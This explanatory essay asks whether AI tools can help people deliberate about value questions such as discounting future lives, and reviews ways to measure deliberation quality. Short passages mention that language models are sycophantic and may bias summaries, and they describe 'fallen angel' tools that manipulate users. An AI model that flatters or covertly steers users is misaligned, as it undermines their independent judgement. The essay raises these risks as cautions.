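# Can AI Help People Reflect Before They Settle Questions of Value?

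## What does it mean to use AI to help people reflect on values?

AI-aided reflection means using an AI system to help people inform, question and organise their own judgement, while leaving the judgement to them. For example, a student might work through the arguments about eating meat with a chatbot and then make up her own mind, or a city might use language models to sort thousands of residents' comments before the residents vote.

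Some philosophers of the long-term future have proposed leaving the hardest questions about values open until after the transition to advanced AI. Using AI to help people reflect matters most for this proposal, because a lot depends on how well people can think when they eventually answer those questions.

### Value choices

A value choice is a decision about what is worth pursuing or protecting, and facts alone do not settle it. One example is how much weight to give the interests of future people. Suppose a government can spend a sum on hospitals now, or on sea walls that will mostly protect people born in the next century. Engineers can estimate how many lives each option would save, and climate scientists can give a range for the sea level, but these estimates do not settle whether a life saved in a hundred years counts as much as a life saved today.

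Economists use the pure rate of time preference to measure how much someone discounts future wellbeing merely because it lies in the future. At a yearly rate r, a harm t years away counts for 1/(1 + r)^t of the same harm now. At a rate of zero, a harm a century away counts in full. At 1% it counts for about 37%, and at 3% for about 5%, so it would take roughly nineteen deaths a century from now to match one today. There are also factual reasons to discount the future, such as that future people may be richer, or may never exist because of a catastrophe. Once the calculation includes those, any remaining discount is a value choice. Two people who agree on every forecast can therefore still differ by a factor of nineteen in how much weight they give the sea wall's benefits a century from now.

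Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told the interviewer Andy Fitch that he thinks future people matter no less than people alive now. He would like institutions to reflect this, and suggests seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords for ombudspersons for future generations. Others think benefits to future generations are worth less than benefits to the living, an objection Ord discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*. There are positions in between, such as the view that everyone's wellbeing counts equally but people owe more to their own children and fellow citizens.

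### Deferral and the long reflection

Deferral means leaving contested value questions open until after the transition to advanced AI. The philosopher William MacAskill argued for this in a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. Asked where society should be heading, he said the key thing was to "punt it". In his view, humanity should first bring the risk of extinction close to zero, then build a society that keeps its options open, and only then work out what is right, over a very long time. He calls that period the long reflection.

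Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives the long reflection the same place. Its strategy, quoted in *What is existential security?*, has three phases: reaching existential security (a state in which the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low), the long reflection, and then achieving that potential. Estimates of the reflection's length collected in the EA Forum's *Long reflection* range from "centuries (or more)" to a million years. In an interview reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill defends the large numbers by comparing the reflection to choosing a career. He argues that a sensible person spends at least a few minutes thinking about her values before she commits to a career, and that ten thousand years is about as small a share of the life of a civilisation that may last billions of years.

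The case for waiting rests on humanity's history of moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he thought slavery was justified. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold views their descendants will find just as appalling, so they should avoid making any of their views permanent. If a civilisation built the discount rate it now favours into the systems that run its economy, and that rate was wrong, the mistake would last as long as those systems did.

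MacAskill rejects the shortcut of telling very capable AI systems to figure out what is right and then do it, which he calls "quite a reckless thing to do". He prefers systems that do moral philosophy and supply arguments while people make the judgements, though he allows that people might hand over decisions gradually over a very long period. His more recent essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal, a society on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. He lists people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values among the conditions that would help such a society. He writes of cultivating them, which implies that they won't be there by default.

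Critics doubt that the questions can wait. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) points out that getting to safety may require a new geopolitical order, and whether to create one is the kind of decision the reflection was supposed to consider. The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, argues that leaving the choice to later generations works well when careful, well-meaning people end up in charge, but those futures already had the least to fear. MacAskill himself thought it very unlikely that events would follow his plan. Reflection is still as important as before. If some value choices will come up during the transition, people need to be able to think well about them then, and not only in some calmer century afterwards.

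### The erosion worry

Whether it helps to defer a question of value depends on how well the people who eventually take it up can deliberate. The erosion worry is that relying on AI weakens people's ability to deliberate in the meantime.

The strongest form of the argument is that people learn to weigh reasons by doing it, in family decisions, at work, and on juries and committees. Capable AI makes it sensible in each case to hand the task to a tool, a practice psychologists call offloading. The skill then fades from lack of practice, though nobody decides to give it up. Judging advice takes much the same skill as forming a view, so people who have lost it can no longer tell good moral advice from bad. When the postponed questions of value come up, they approve whatever their AI systems propose, and everyone involved believes that humanity has chosen freely.

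Several writers hold parts of this view. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word "enfeeblement" for the gradual loss of human capabilities through overdependence on AI, and says people could lose the ability to recognise when an AI recommendation is inappropriate. *The AI Bargain* (2026) uses the philosopher Shannon Vallor's phrase "moral deskilling" and compares it with the way GPS has weakened map reading. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because a driver whose GPS fails discovers at once that she cannot read a map, whereas someone whose moral reasoning has got worse gets no such signal. An audit of the AI's answers might also miss the problem. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that a tool can be fair in its current outputs and still make it harder for people to contest decisions later.

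*AI as IA* (2025) acknowledges the fear that regular outsourcing would cause moral reasoning to atrophy, but answers that many uses of AI advisers need not replace that reasoning and could enrich it. A reflection that lasted ten thousand years would also leave time to relearn a lost skill. But that helps only if nobody has done anything irreversible in the meantime, and MacAskill expects the transition to bring decisions that could set the course of the future indefinitely. Experiments are needed to measure how much skill people lose, and the title of one paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), gives some reason to take the worry seriously.

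### Four families of tools

The optimistic answer is that people can also use AI to exercise their ability to deliberate. The tools that might help them do this fall into four groups.

AI tutors explain a subject, set exercises and adapt to what the learner gets wrong. A citizen who has to vote on the sea wall could use one to learn what a discount rate is, then work out for herself how the wall's value changes when the rate rises from 1% to 3%. Forethought's *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* sketches a similar system that builds a personal curriculum around the gaps in someone's knowledge.

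Socratic dialogue tools ask the user questions where a tutor would explain. For example, if a user types that future people matter less than living ones, the program asks whether people on the other side of the world also matter less and, if not, why distance in time should differ from distance in space. She may have a good answer, such as that she has obligations to people who share her institutions, and the next question tests it. Forethought has also sketched a tool of this kind, an always-available coach that asks probing questions and pushes back when that would help. The organisation hopes others will build both designs.

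An argument map is a diagram that puts a main claim at the top, the reasons for it below, and each objection under the specific reason it counters. For example, a map might support the claim "public agencies should not discount future wellbeing" with the reason that a person's date of birth is morally irrelevant. Under that reason, it might place the objection that family ties are morally relevant and weaken over generations. People drew argument maps long before language models existed, but a model can draft one from an essay or suggest an objection the author missed.

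Deliberation platforms are websites where many people discuss a public question. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes several, including Pol.is and deliberation.io. Designers of these platforms limit how often each person can comment, for example, or require participants to engage with other people's views before adding their own. Pol.is also groups opinions into clusters in real time. A parliament considering Ord's seats for future generations could put the proposal on such a platform and see where supporters and opponents agree. Any AI-generated summaries of the discussion would need checking, since Enríquez and colleagues note that text generated by language models often underrepresents minority viewpoints.

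The boundaries between these families are loose. A general-purpose chatbot can do something of all four jobs, depending on what the user types.

### Informing, questioning, recommending

The type of tool matters less to the worry about erosion than what the AI contributes to the choice. The AI can supply information, question a person's reasoning, or recommend an answer.

In the sea-wall case, an AI supplies information when it gives a user projected flood deaths or summarizes what philosophers have written for and against discounting. It questions her reasoning when it points out that she rejected discounting for climate policy but accepted it for pensions ten minutes earlier. It recommends an answer when it advises her to set the discount rate at zero.

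Information and questions leave the user with work to do, but a recommendation may not, because she can simply adopt it instead of examining it as one more argument. *AI as IA* imagines a man who carries a moral adviser on his phone and always accepts its advice without hesitation. The paper argues that someone who systematically deferred in this way on weighty choices, and could only repeat the device's rationale, would have failed to develop an important part of himself. This suggests that a workable test of whether someone has used an AI to reflect, rather than handed over the choice, is whether she can defend her conclusion and answer objections to it without the AI. Enríquez and colleagues draw a similar line for politics, where they want AI to inform and enable citizens' choices but not make them.

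The line between helping people reflect and steering them is less clear in practice. An AI that tells the user how many billions of people might one day live, but not how poorly anyone can predict the effects of today's policies on them, has already favored one side. Questions can also steer people toward an answer. Enríquez and colleagues point to the sycophancy of language models, their tendency to agree with whoever is using them, which would make them poor at challenging a user's views.

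### Terms from the research

Whether any of these tools improve people's thinking is partly an empirical question, and the studies that address it share a vocabulary.

In a randomized trial, researchers assign participants by chance to groups that receive different treatments. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from either the treatment or luck, and statistics can estimate how much luck might have contributed. The control group does not receive the treatment under study. What it receives instead matters a good deal, because an AI tutor that works better than no lesson may still work less well than an hour with a decent textbook.

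Preregistration means researchers publish their hypotheses, main outcome and planned analysis before they see the data. Without it, a team can measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that happened to come out well.

Researchers usually report a trial's effects in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by it. If test scores have an SD of 15 points and the AI group averages 4.5 points more than the control group, the effect is 0.3 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves the median person to about the 62nd percentile. Readers can use this unit to compare effects on a test marked out of 20 with effects on one marked out of 100, but it doesn't show whether either test measured anything worth having.

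A deliberative poll is a method for finding out what the public would think under better conditions. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced material and moderated discussion, and then survey them again. Most respondents would be improvising if they were asked without preparation how much weight policy should give to people born after 2100. The second survey is meant to capture their considered judgement, the view they hold after learning the relevant facts and weighing the opposing reasons. The method is expensive because it needs trained facilitators, careful sampling, a venue and payment for participants. According to Enríquez and colleagues, these requirements limit even well-funded polls to a few hundred people. A deliberative poll is also not a randomized trial unless the organisers add a control group that answers both surveys but skips the discussion. Without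 that group, if participants changed their minds about sea walls, the cause could be either the deliberation or a flood that made the news between the two surveys.

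## Why might AI leave people better prepared to choose?

The optimistic argument about AI is that a cheap tool could give almost anyone, before a value choice, something like the preparation that a deliberative poll gives a few hundred people. The argument needs six premises:

1. People's actual judgements fall short of their considered judgements, because they lack information, attention and time.
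2. AI can make up for these shortages cheaply.
3. The help leaves the ability to deliberate in the person.
4. People will use AI this way, even when they could just ask it for an answer.
5. Gains in individual judgement add up to better collective judgement.
6. The tool does not fix the answer that people reach.

If all six claims are true, people who reflect with AI during the transition will be better prepared for the value choices they have postponed. Easier access to information alone would show only that people choose better while they are using AI. Answering the worry that AI erodes people's ability to choose also requires that they keep the improved ability when they stop using it.

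### What people lack and what AI can supply

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob, Oly Sourbut and Rose Hadshar, gives three reasons why people decide less well than they could. Learning takes effort, and attention is scarce. Gathering and combining the relevant information takes a lot of work. People also choose under pressure, in ways that don't reflect their considered values. The note is concerned with fairly ordinary mistakes, such as signing a contract without reading the fine print.

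People can discover that a contract was bad when the bill arrives, but no such event shows them that they chose the wrong discount rate, so this argument can judge value choices only by the person's own considered judgement. Forethought accepts that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world, but is inclined to think it better overall if people decide well by their own standards. The premise that people fall short of their considered judgements would be false if those who received the facts, the opposing reasons and time to think mostly kept their original views.

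People might also lack motivation more than information. In a comment on a later Forethought article about AI and epistemics (how people work out what is true), one reader argues that most of the task is getting people to try to understand things accurately. People who feel threatened tend to hold beliefs that keep their alliances together. A better briefing does little to help someone whose opinion about the sea wall mainly shows her neighbours which side she is on.

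Forethought's article *AI for epistemics* gives two reasons to think AI can help. AI will think much more cheaply and quickly than people do, and it can spread knowledge beyond the expert communities that now hold it. Another commenter, on the LessWrong forum's copy of the article, replies that AI systems already have both advantages, yet have been surprisingly unhelpful outside fields like mathematics and coding. Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, and philosophy has few of those. The computer engineer Wei Dai fears that AI could even slow philosophy down, because it may be good at producing plausible arguments and convincing people that they are true.

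These objections are weaker against a tool that sets out the known arguments about discounting than against one that has to rule on them. But even a Socratic tool has to choose which objections to raise, and that takes some philosophical judgement. The premise that AI can supply the help would fail if philosophers checked such a tool's briefings and found plausible-sounding errors that ordinary users missed. It would also fail if the help came too late. Lukas Finnveden, in *Project ideas* (2024), points out that AI may become able to analyse these questions only after it has the capabilities that make them urgent, by which time people may have locked in poorly considered views.

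### Three designs from Forethought

Forethought sketches five tools, which it calls "angels-on-the-shoulder". One is a content feed that recommends what people will later be glad to have read, and another is the AI tutor mentioned earlier. The other three (deep briefing, reflection scaffolding and guardian angels) are meant for people facing a decision.

Deep briefing would give anyone the equivalent of an expert chief of staff. The system would first ask the user what she is deciding and what matters to her, and read her email or other files for context. It would then look for precedents, work out who has a stake and how much power they hold, generate options and search for their weak points. Finally, it would write a short brief on the top options and their trade-offs, with a confidence level on each point. The user could expand any section or rerun the analysis with different assumptions.

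A minister deciding on the sea wall could run the brief at discount rates of 1% and 3% and see which conclusions change. That would separate the value choice from the engineering. A weakness of the design is that a brief can list top options only if the system has already ranked them, and ranking a sea wall against a hospital requires assuming a discount rate.

Forethought thinks AI systems already help with similar work, but it names two difficulties. Much of the context of a real decision is hard to put into words, so the system may never receive it. Language models also give good advice in standard situations but do worse when the answer depends on details. Forethought expects people to check the analysis for errors at first, which assumes people can still spot them.

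Reflection scaffolding, as Forethought describes it, is a Socratic coach for decisions that people regret for reasons other than missing facts. The coach builds a picture of the user from her journals, voice notes and conversations, and stores it on her device. It lets her do most of the talking and sometimes repeats back something she said. One aim is to help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want. For example, a councillor who says future people count equally might have to work out whether she believes it or only feels that a decent person would say so. Forethought thinks a moderately useful version shouldn't be too hard to build, since many people already use chatbots for roughly this purpose. The design includes a module that detects mental health crises and refers the user to expert help.

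A guardian angel tool would run constantly on top of the user's mail, chat and documents, watching for common risks (legal, financial, ethical, interpersonal) and for signs that the user is tired or in a hurry. Depending on how serious the problem looks, it would do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning. It could also alert a trusted third party if the user has opted in. A first version might only catch angry emails before they are sent. According to Forethought, no part of this is obviously infeasible today, but it would take a major software project, and people will switch the tool off if it is often wrong. It would also do more to help people act on values they have already stated than to help them work out what those values should be.

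Forethought argues in *AI for AI for epistemics* that model quality was the main obstacle to useful tools two years earlier, but that many such tools could probably run on current models. None of this is evidence that the tools improve anyone's judgement. *Design Sketches* is, by its authors' account, a rough research note.

They also warn about "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. Both kinds of tool can use the same components. A guardian angel has to detect when its user is too tired to decide well, and a company could use the same detector to time its sales pitches. A coach that can identify which of her values a user is unsure about can also identify where she would be easiest to sway.

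### Tools that strengthen an ability and tools that replace it

Even an honest tool might leave its user less able to think without it. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, sorts tools by this effect in his Nautilus essay *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016). He calls an abacus a complementary cognitive artefact, because practised users form a mental model of it and can then calculate without it. Maps and slide rules belong in the same group. A calculator is a competitive cognitive artefact, because it makes people faster at arithmetic while they have it but no better once they lose it. Krakauer puts GPS and the machine learning in phone apps with the calculator.

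Suppose a person is tested on a task before she first uses a tool and again after it is taken away. An abacus leaves her second score higher than her first, while a calculator, on Krakauer's account, leaves the two equal. The erosion worry is that AI leaves the second score lower. This is a stronger claim than that AI is competitive in Krakauer's sense, because a competitive tool need not erode any ability. The premise that help leaves the person with the ability fails if second scores are lower across the tools people actually use for reflection. A child who grows up with the tool has no useful first score, so researchers would have to compare her with children who learned without it.

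John Danaher, a legal philosopher who replied to Krakauer on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, thinks Krakauer's two categories are too few. He thinks much better with a notepad and pen, but they don't train him to manage without them, and they don't do his thinking for him. He also discusses the objection that tools change which mental tasks people need to do. Socrates complained in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would ruin memory, but hardly anyone now wishes it had never been invented. People who no longer had to memorise so much could spend the effort on using what they knew.

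Danaher doesn't find this fully reassuring. If technology comes to outperform people at every mental task, there may be no better task for them to move on to. He also cites Evan Selinger's argument that some activities, such as telling someone you love them, get their value from a person being consciously present in them. Choosing one's values is plausibly one of these activities. The notepad example still supports the optimist, since people may not need to reflect as well without AI as with it, provided they can tell when its contributions are bad.

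### Seven deliberative capacities

In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) apply Krakauer's distinction to citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people meet to weigh evidence and make recommendations. They wrote the paper for DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes such assemblies. They argue that assemblies are valuable partly because they exercise seven capacities: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (sharing feelings and tolerating conflict), collaboration, imagination and facilitation. For each capacity, they contrast uses of AI that would replace it with uses that would strengthen it.

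| Capacity | Competitive use | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | A chatbot infers a participant's position from her demographic data | Prompts ask her to state her own values and bring out tensions in her reasoning |
| Reasoning | AI weighs the competing perspectives on citizens' behalf | AI turns a dense information pack into podcasts, videos or images |
| Collaboration | A model summarises the transcripts, and organisers present the result to the group as "what you said" | A facilitator reviews a first-pass summary, and the group revises it together |

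Assemblies in Japan have tried the complementary approach to self-reflection with an app called Cartographer. After an expert speaks, each member uses the app alone to work out what she thinks and what she doesn't yet understand. The small groups then look at everyone's results on a shared screen before they start talking, so the most confident speakers have less chance to set the agenda. One of the developers, Shutaro Aoyama, has written that the order of the questions and the wording of the summaries still shape what people think. He warns of "ventriloquism with good UX", in which the system composes a coherent view and the user takes it for her own.

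Chwalisz and colleagues accept some automation. They think participants lose almost nothing when transcription and translation are automated, because taking notes doesn't make people better citizens. Automating a first-pass summary takes away some practice but may be worthwhile. In Esch-sur-Alzette, for example, a 40-person assembly deliberated in seven languages, and each member received a summary in their own language that a facilitator had reviewed. But Chwalisz and colleagues think that handing over the work of making sense of the discussion defeats the assembly's purpose.

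It is often unclear whether a use of AI is complementary or competitive. Chwalisz and colleagues count it as complementary when AI reduces a long list of citizens' questions to a number that experts can answer. They say that citizens still do the prioritising, but their overview table lists it as the AI's task. A podcast may reach people who would never have opened the information pack, but it may also leave others with less practice at reading difficult evidence. Krakauer's test could settle such cases, but Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that many of these technologies have not undergone it, so they reason about which category each is likely to fit. They also call a tool complementary if the ability persists without it. By that wording, a tool that left people exactly as able as before would seem to pass, whereas Krakauer would class it as competitive.

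The typology is a hypothesis about how AI affects people who deliberate. The authors drew the seven capacities from their experience of running assemblies, and say that the list is not exhaustive and that the capacities overlap. They leave future researchers to develop measures of whether each capacity grows or weakens, using interviews, surveys and observation over long periods. The experimental evidence they cite comes from other tasks. In a study by Liu and colleagues (2026), for example, ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading lowered performance once the help stopped.

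### From individual use to a collective choice

AI tools for reflection can only help people who use them, and Forethought expects that many won't care enough to look for one. Those with the most to gain from a reflective coach may be the least willing to try it, since they tend to have fixed beliefs. Forethought is particularly worried about decision-makers in governments and AI companies, whose blind spots affect everyone else. It suggests starting with organisations that want to avoid expensive mistakes, such as those in finance or law, and building the tools into software people already use. That could well spread briefing tools, but a bank that buys one to catch bad trades won't necessarily use it for moral reflection. If usage records showed that people with a Socratic tool at hand still mostly asked for a verdict, that would be evidence against the premise that people will choose to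 reflect.

In *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), Forethought expects better individual decisions, together with tools for coordination, to produce fewer mistakes, more trust and less conflict, though it allows that deep disagreements about values might remain. Better individual decisions might not lead to better collective ones if everyone picked up the same mistake from the same system, or if people came to the discussion less willing to listen. Chwalisz and colleagues suggest that someone who has explored a topic with a chatbot may arrive at an assembly with answers rather than questions. To test this, researchers would need to compare the decisions of groups that prepared with and without AI, because individual scores could rise even if the discussion got worse.

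The premise that the tool does not determine the answer could be false even if nobody intends to bias it. Forethought imagines a company that trains its model partly on its own profits and never notices how this biases what the model tells people. Researchers could look for such effects by giving similar groups the same facts through tools from different developers. If people's conclusions about future generations depended on which tool they used, the tools would be partly determining the answer. Agreement among users of a single tool would be weaker evidence of this influence, since people also converge when an argument is good. Even if every tool led to the same conclusions, all of them might be built around the same idea of good reflection, and the charge of circularity starts from this possibility.

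## What would show that people are reasoning better about values?

Trials of AI-aided reflection have to measure things such as what people know, how they argue, or whether they still stand by a decision months later, because value choices can't be graded against known answers the way mathematics problems can. Each of these measures captures part of good reasoning, but scores on any of them can improve when the reasoning has not.

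### Changed minds, satisfied users and consensus

Changes of mind are the easiest thing to measure, but they don't by themselves show better reasoning. Suppose a third of a group switch from opposing the sea wall to supporting it after an hour with a chatbot. They may have met a consideration they had overlooked, or the chatbot may have worn them down. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, point out that opinions also shift for reasons unrelated to deliberation, as when discussion makes a group more polarized. Someone who examined the objections and kept her view may have reasoned as well as someone who switched.

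User satisfaction is even weaker evidence that people are reasoning better. A sycophantic chatbot is pleasant to use and doesn't make people defend their views, whereas a good Socratic session might well annoy them.

Wider consensus may not show that people are reasoning better, because their answers can converge without any discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two online deliberative polls that Stanford University ran with Meta. Each had a control group that answered the same survey twice, with no briefing or discussion in between. In the 2022 poll, the spread of the control group's answers narrowed on 69 of 71 questions, while disagreement among the people who deliberated grew on 28. Judged by consensus alone, the control group would often have done better than the people who deliberated.

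### Opinion mixing

Goyal and colleagues propose looking at whether people change places relative to one another, which they call opinion mixing. They measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. For every pair of participants, they check whether the person who gave the higher rating before the discussion still gives the higher one afterwards:

τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that swapped) / all pairs

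A τ of 1 means that nobody changed places, and a τ of 0 means that half the pairs swapped. For example, suppose five people rate a proposal before and after a discussion:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eve | Mean | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | |
| After, if everyone moves up by two | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| After, if people change places | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 |

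If everyone moves up by two, the mean rises by two but the order stays the same. In the last row, Ana has overtaken Ben and Cleo, and Dev has overtaken Eve. Three of the ten pairs have swapped and seven have not, so τ is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. The mean and spread are the same as before, so a pollster who saw only those figures would think nothing had changed.

In the 2022 poll, 6,342 people in 32 countries deliberated about safety and governance in virtual reality. Their median correlation (τ) across the questions was 0.248, compared with 0.296 in the control group. In the 2023 poll, 1,529 people deliberated about generative AI, and their median was 0.327, compared with 0.385 in the control group. The deliberators had a lower correlation than the control group on 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second.

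The effect is consistent but small. A τ of 0.296 means about 35% of pairs swapped order, and a τ of 0.248 means about 38% did. Most of the reshuffling therefore happened without deliberation, partly because people don't give exactly the same answer twice.

Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra mixing as a sign that people reconsidered. That is plausible, but confusion would also produce mixing. If a chatbot confused its users so badly that they answered the second survey at random, τ would fall to about zero. Mixing can show that a discussion did more than push everyone in one direction, but not that people ended up with better reasons.

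The same researchers studied a third event to look for the reasons. In it, 617 people in the United States discussed political and economic reforms. Groups whose members spoke more in favour of a proposal moved further towards it, and this link was stronger where speakers justified their points. New ideas made no detectable difference. However, a statement counted as justified if it included "examples or anecdotes", so the result may show only that stories persuade people. The event also had no control group, and people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because they had already changed their minds.

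### Testing individuals

Knowledge tests are the simplest measure of an individual. Researchers ask factual questions before and after, and count the correct answers. A question about the sea wall might ask how much weight a 3% discount rate gives to a harm a century away. These tests are cheap to run and hard to fake, but someone can score full marks without having thought about whether future people matter equally. The choice of questions can also bias the result. A tool that taught only the facts in favour of the wall would raise scores on a test of those facts, so a fair test needs to include facts that are awkward for each side.

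The Defining Issues Test is meant to measure moral reasoning itself. The psychologist James Rest created it in the 1970s, based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral thinking develops in stages, from avoiding punishment, through respect for rules, to general principles. The test taker reads a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug that his dying wife needs. She rates a list of considerations for importance and ranks the top four, which receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Her main score is the percentage of points given to considerations the theory classes as principled. If only her first and third choices are principled, she earns 6 of the 10 points for that dilemma.

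People taking the test only have to recognise principled considerations on a list, which is easier than thinking of them. The scoring also treats one style of moral thought as more advanced than the others. Nicholas Emler and colleagues reported in 1983 that conservative and moderate students could raise their scores by answering as a political radical would. These students evidently already understood the considerations that the test ranks higher, but had chosen others. An AI coach that taught people to talk about rights and principles could probably raise their scores without improving their judgement.

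Integrative complexity measures how someone's thinking is structured, regardless of the conclusion they reach. Trained coders score a passage of speech or writing from 1 to 7. A passage scores 1 if it presents only one view of the issue, about 3 if it presents several perspectives as legitimate, and 5 or more if it also explains how they bear on each other. A resident who writes that the sea wall is a waste of money would score 1. She would score higher if she acknowledged the claims of future residents and explained when they should outweigh the need for a hospital.

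A complex view can still be wrong. In 1994, Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored political rhetoric from the years before the American Civil War for complexity. Politicians in the middle, who were willing to tolerate slavery where it already existed, scored highest. Abolitionists and slavery's most committed defenders both scored low. In a trial that treated complexity as the goal, an abolitionist's move towards compromise would have counted as progress.

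### Scoring a discussion

Other measures apply to groups. The Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, built on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of fair argument, scores what people say to each other. Coders take each speech that proposes or opposes some decision and score it on seven points:

- whether the speaker could take part without disruptive interruption
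- how fully the speaker justified the demand
- whether the speaker appealed to group interests or to the common good
- respect for the groups that the policy would help
- respect for other people's demands
- respect for counterarguments
- whether the speaker offered a compromise

The scale for justification runs from 0 to 3. "We should build the wall" scores 0 because it gives no reason. "We should build it, remember the last storm" scores 1 because the speaker hasn't explained how the wall would have helped. "We should build it because it would keep the next surge out of the streets below the station" scores 2 because it does explain how the wall would help. Two complete justifications score 3.

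Steenbergen and colleagues tested the index on a 1998 debate in the British House of Commons. Two of them separately coded 56 speeches and agreed on 91.5% of judgements overall, but on only 73% of those about the level of justification. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that the index leaves out the speaker's sincerity and tone, and the substance of the arguments. A speaker who gives two complete justifications from false premises therefore gets full marks for justification. The index also favours some values over others, because it ranks appeals to the common good above appeals to a group's interests. Someone who believes that people owe more to their fellow citizens than to strangers could lose points for arguing from that belief. Bächtiger and Lindell note in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites* that there is also no agreed score at which a discussion counts as good.

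Niemeyer and colleagues designed the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to measure what a discussion produces. Each participant privately rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a few policy options, once before the discussion and once after. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings do. If the group shares an understanding of how the considerations bear on the options, the two correlations should be similar. People who see the issue alike should want similar policies, and people who see it differently should disagree about policy to about the same extent. In the form given by Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, the index is:

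DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

If two residents' ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.6 but their policy rankings correlate at only 0.1, the gap is 0.5 and their score is 0. If their rankings correlate at 0.5 instead, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the score rises to 0.8. Two residents who disagree about nearly everything can score just as well, as long as they disagree about the policy as much as about the considerations.

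One of the forums was a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Before they deliberated, the 12 jurors agreed fairly widely about the considerations but not about what to do with the road, and their DRI was −0.07. Afterwards it was 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues blame the low starting score on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. Across 19 forums the DRI rose in 16, by an average of 0.113. In a Swedish study with a control group, it rose for the two groups that deliberated but not for people who only answered the surveys.

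A high DRI shows that a group's reasons and conclusions fit together, but the reasons may still be false. Niemeyer and colleagues also accept that the index could rise if participants unconsciously adopted a framework from the experts who briefed them. They think this is unlikely when speakers represent several sides, and found no sign of it in their forums. This is less reassuring for AI-aided reflection, where a single system might brief everyone. The statements that participants rate usually come from long interviews and media coverage, but *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) proposes using AI to collect them faster and from more sources. If the same model wrote both the briefing and the statements, participants might seem more consistent just because they had learned its way of dividing up the issue.

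A good discussion doesn't always lead to a good result. Flechtner reviewed 1,980 simulated deliberations, each among five AI agents, on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents' discussions were about as good as human ones on process measures like those in the DQI. But their DRI gains were small, and came mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. The agents also began with only about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. These results are a good reason not to rely on the DQI alone, though they don't show that people who use AI would reason the same way.

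### Letting language models do the scoring

Human coders are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to score discussions. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of 30 statements with those of eight research assistants. They treated the average rating of the assistants not being tested as the correct answer. GPT-4 came closer to that average than individual assistants did, but groups of three assistants came closer than GPT-4 on all four criteria. Agreement among the assistants was only weak to moderate.

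GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may follow a coding scheme more accurately, but establishing the correct score is harder. Goyal and colleagues had four graduate students label 40 statements as supporting, opposing or neutral, which is simpler than judging the quality of an argument. All four agreed on only 15 statements. The model matched or beat the students at predicting the other students' labels, so it is a reasonable substitute for one more student. But if the students make the same mistakes, a model that predicts their labels well will repeat them.

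*From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) describes a method in which language models also write the coding scheme. The researchers check how far different models agree when they apply it, then compare the final scores with other indicators of quality that human annotators have validated. The second check matters more because AI judges can agree on superficial features of a text and miss its substance, as research cited by Flechtner found. This is a particular risk in trials of AI-aided reflection, because participants who have practised with a chatbot may pick up its style, which a similar model might then score highly.

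Automated scoring also makes it practical to measure more than polite argument. Frey, Puschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, used an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) to score 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. Public speakers were mostly civil, rational and constructive. Other users were ruder but engaged with each other more. Which group deliberated better depends on how much weight the scorer gives to civility. A group experiment, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), used a model to score chat messages on an adapted DQI and had people check a random sample of 108.

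### Later endorsement and conduct

If considered judgement is the standard, one possible test is to ask people some months later whether they still endorse their decisions. Regret can reveal that someone chose under pressure or misunderstood her own priorities. But people also grow attached to whatever they chose, and endorsement can be shallow. In a 2012 experiment, Lars Hall and colleagues used a questionnaire that secretly reversed some of the moral opinions people had just given. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally said. So although being able to defend a view without the AI is a useful sign that someone has reflected, it doesn't prove that the view came from reflection.

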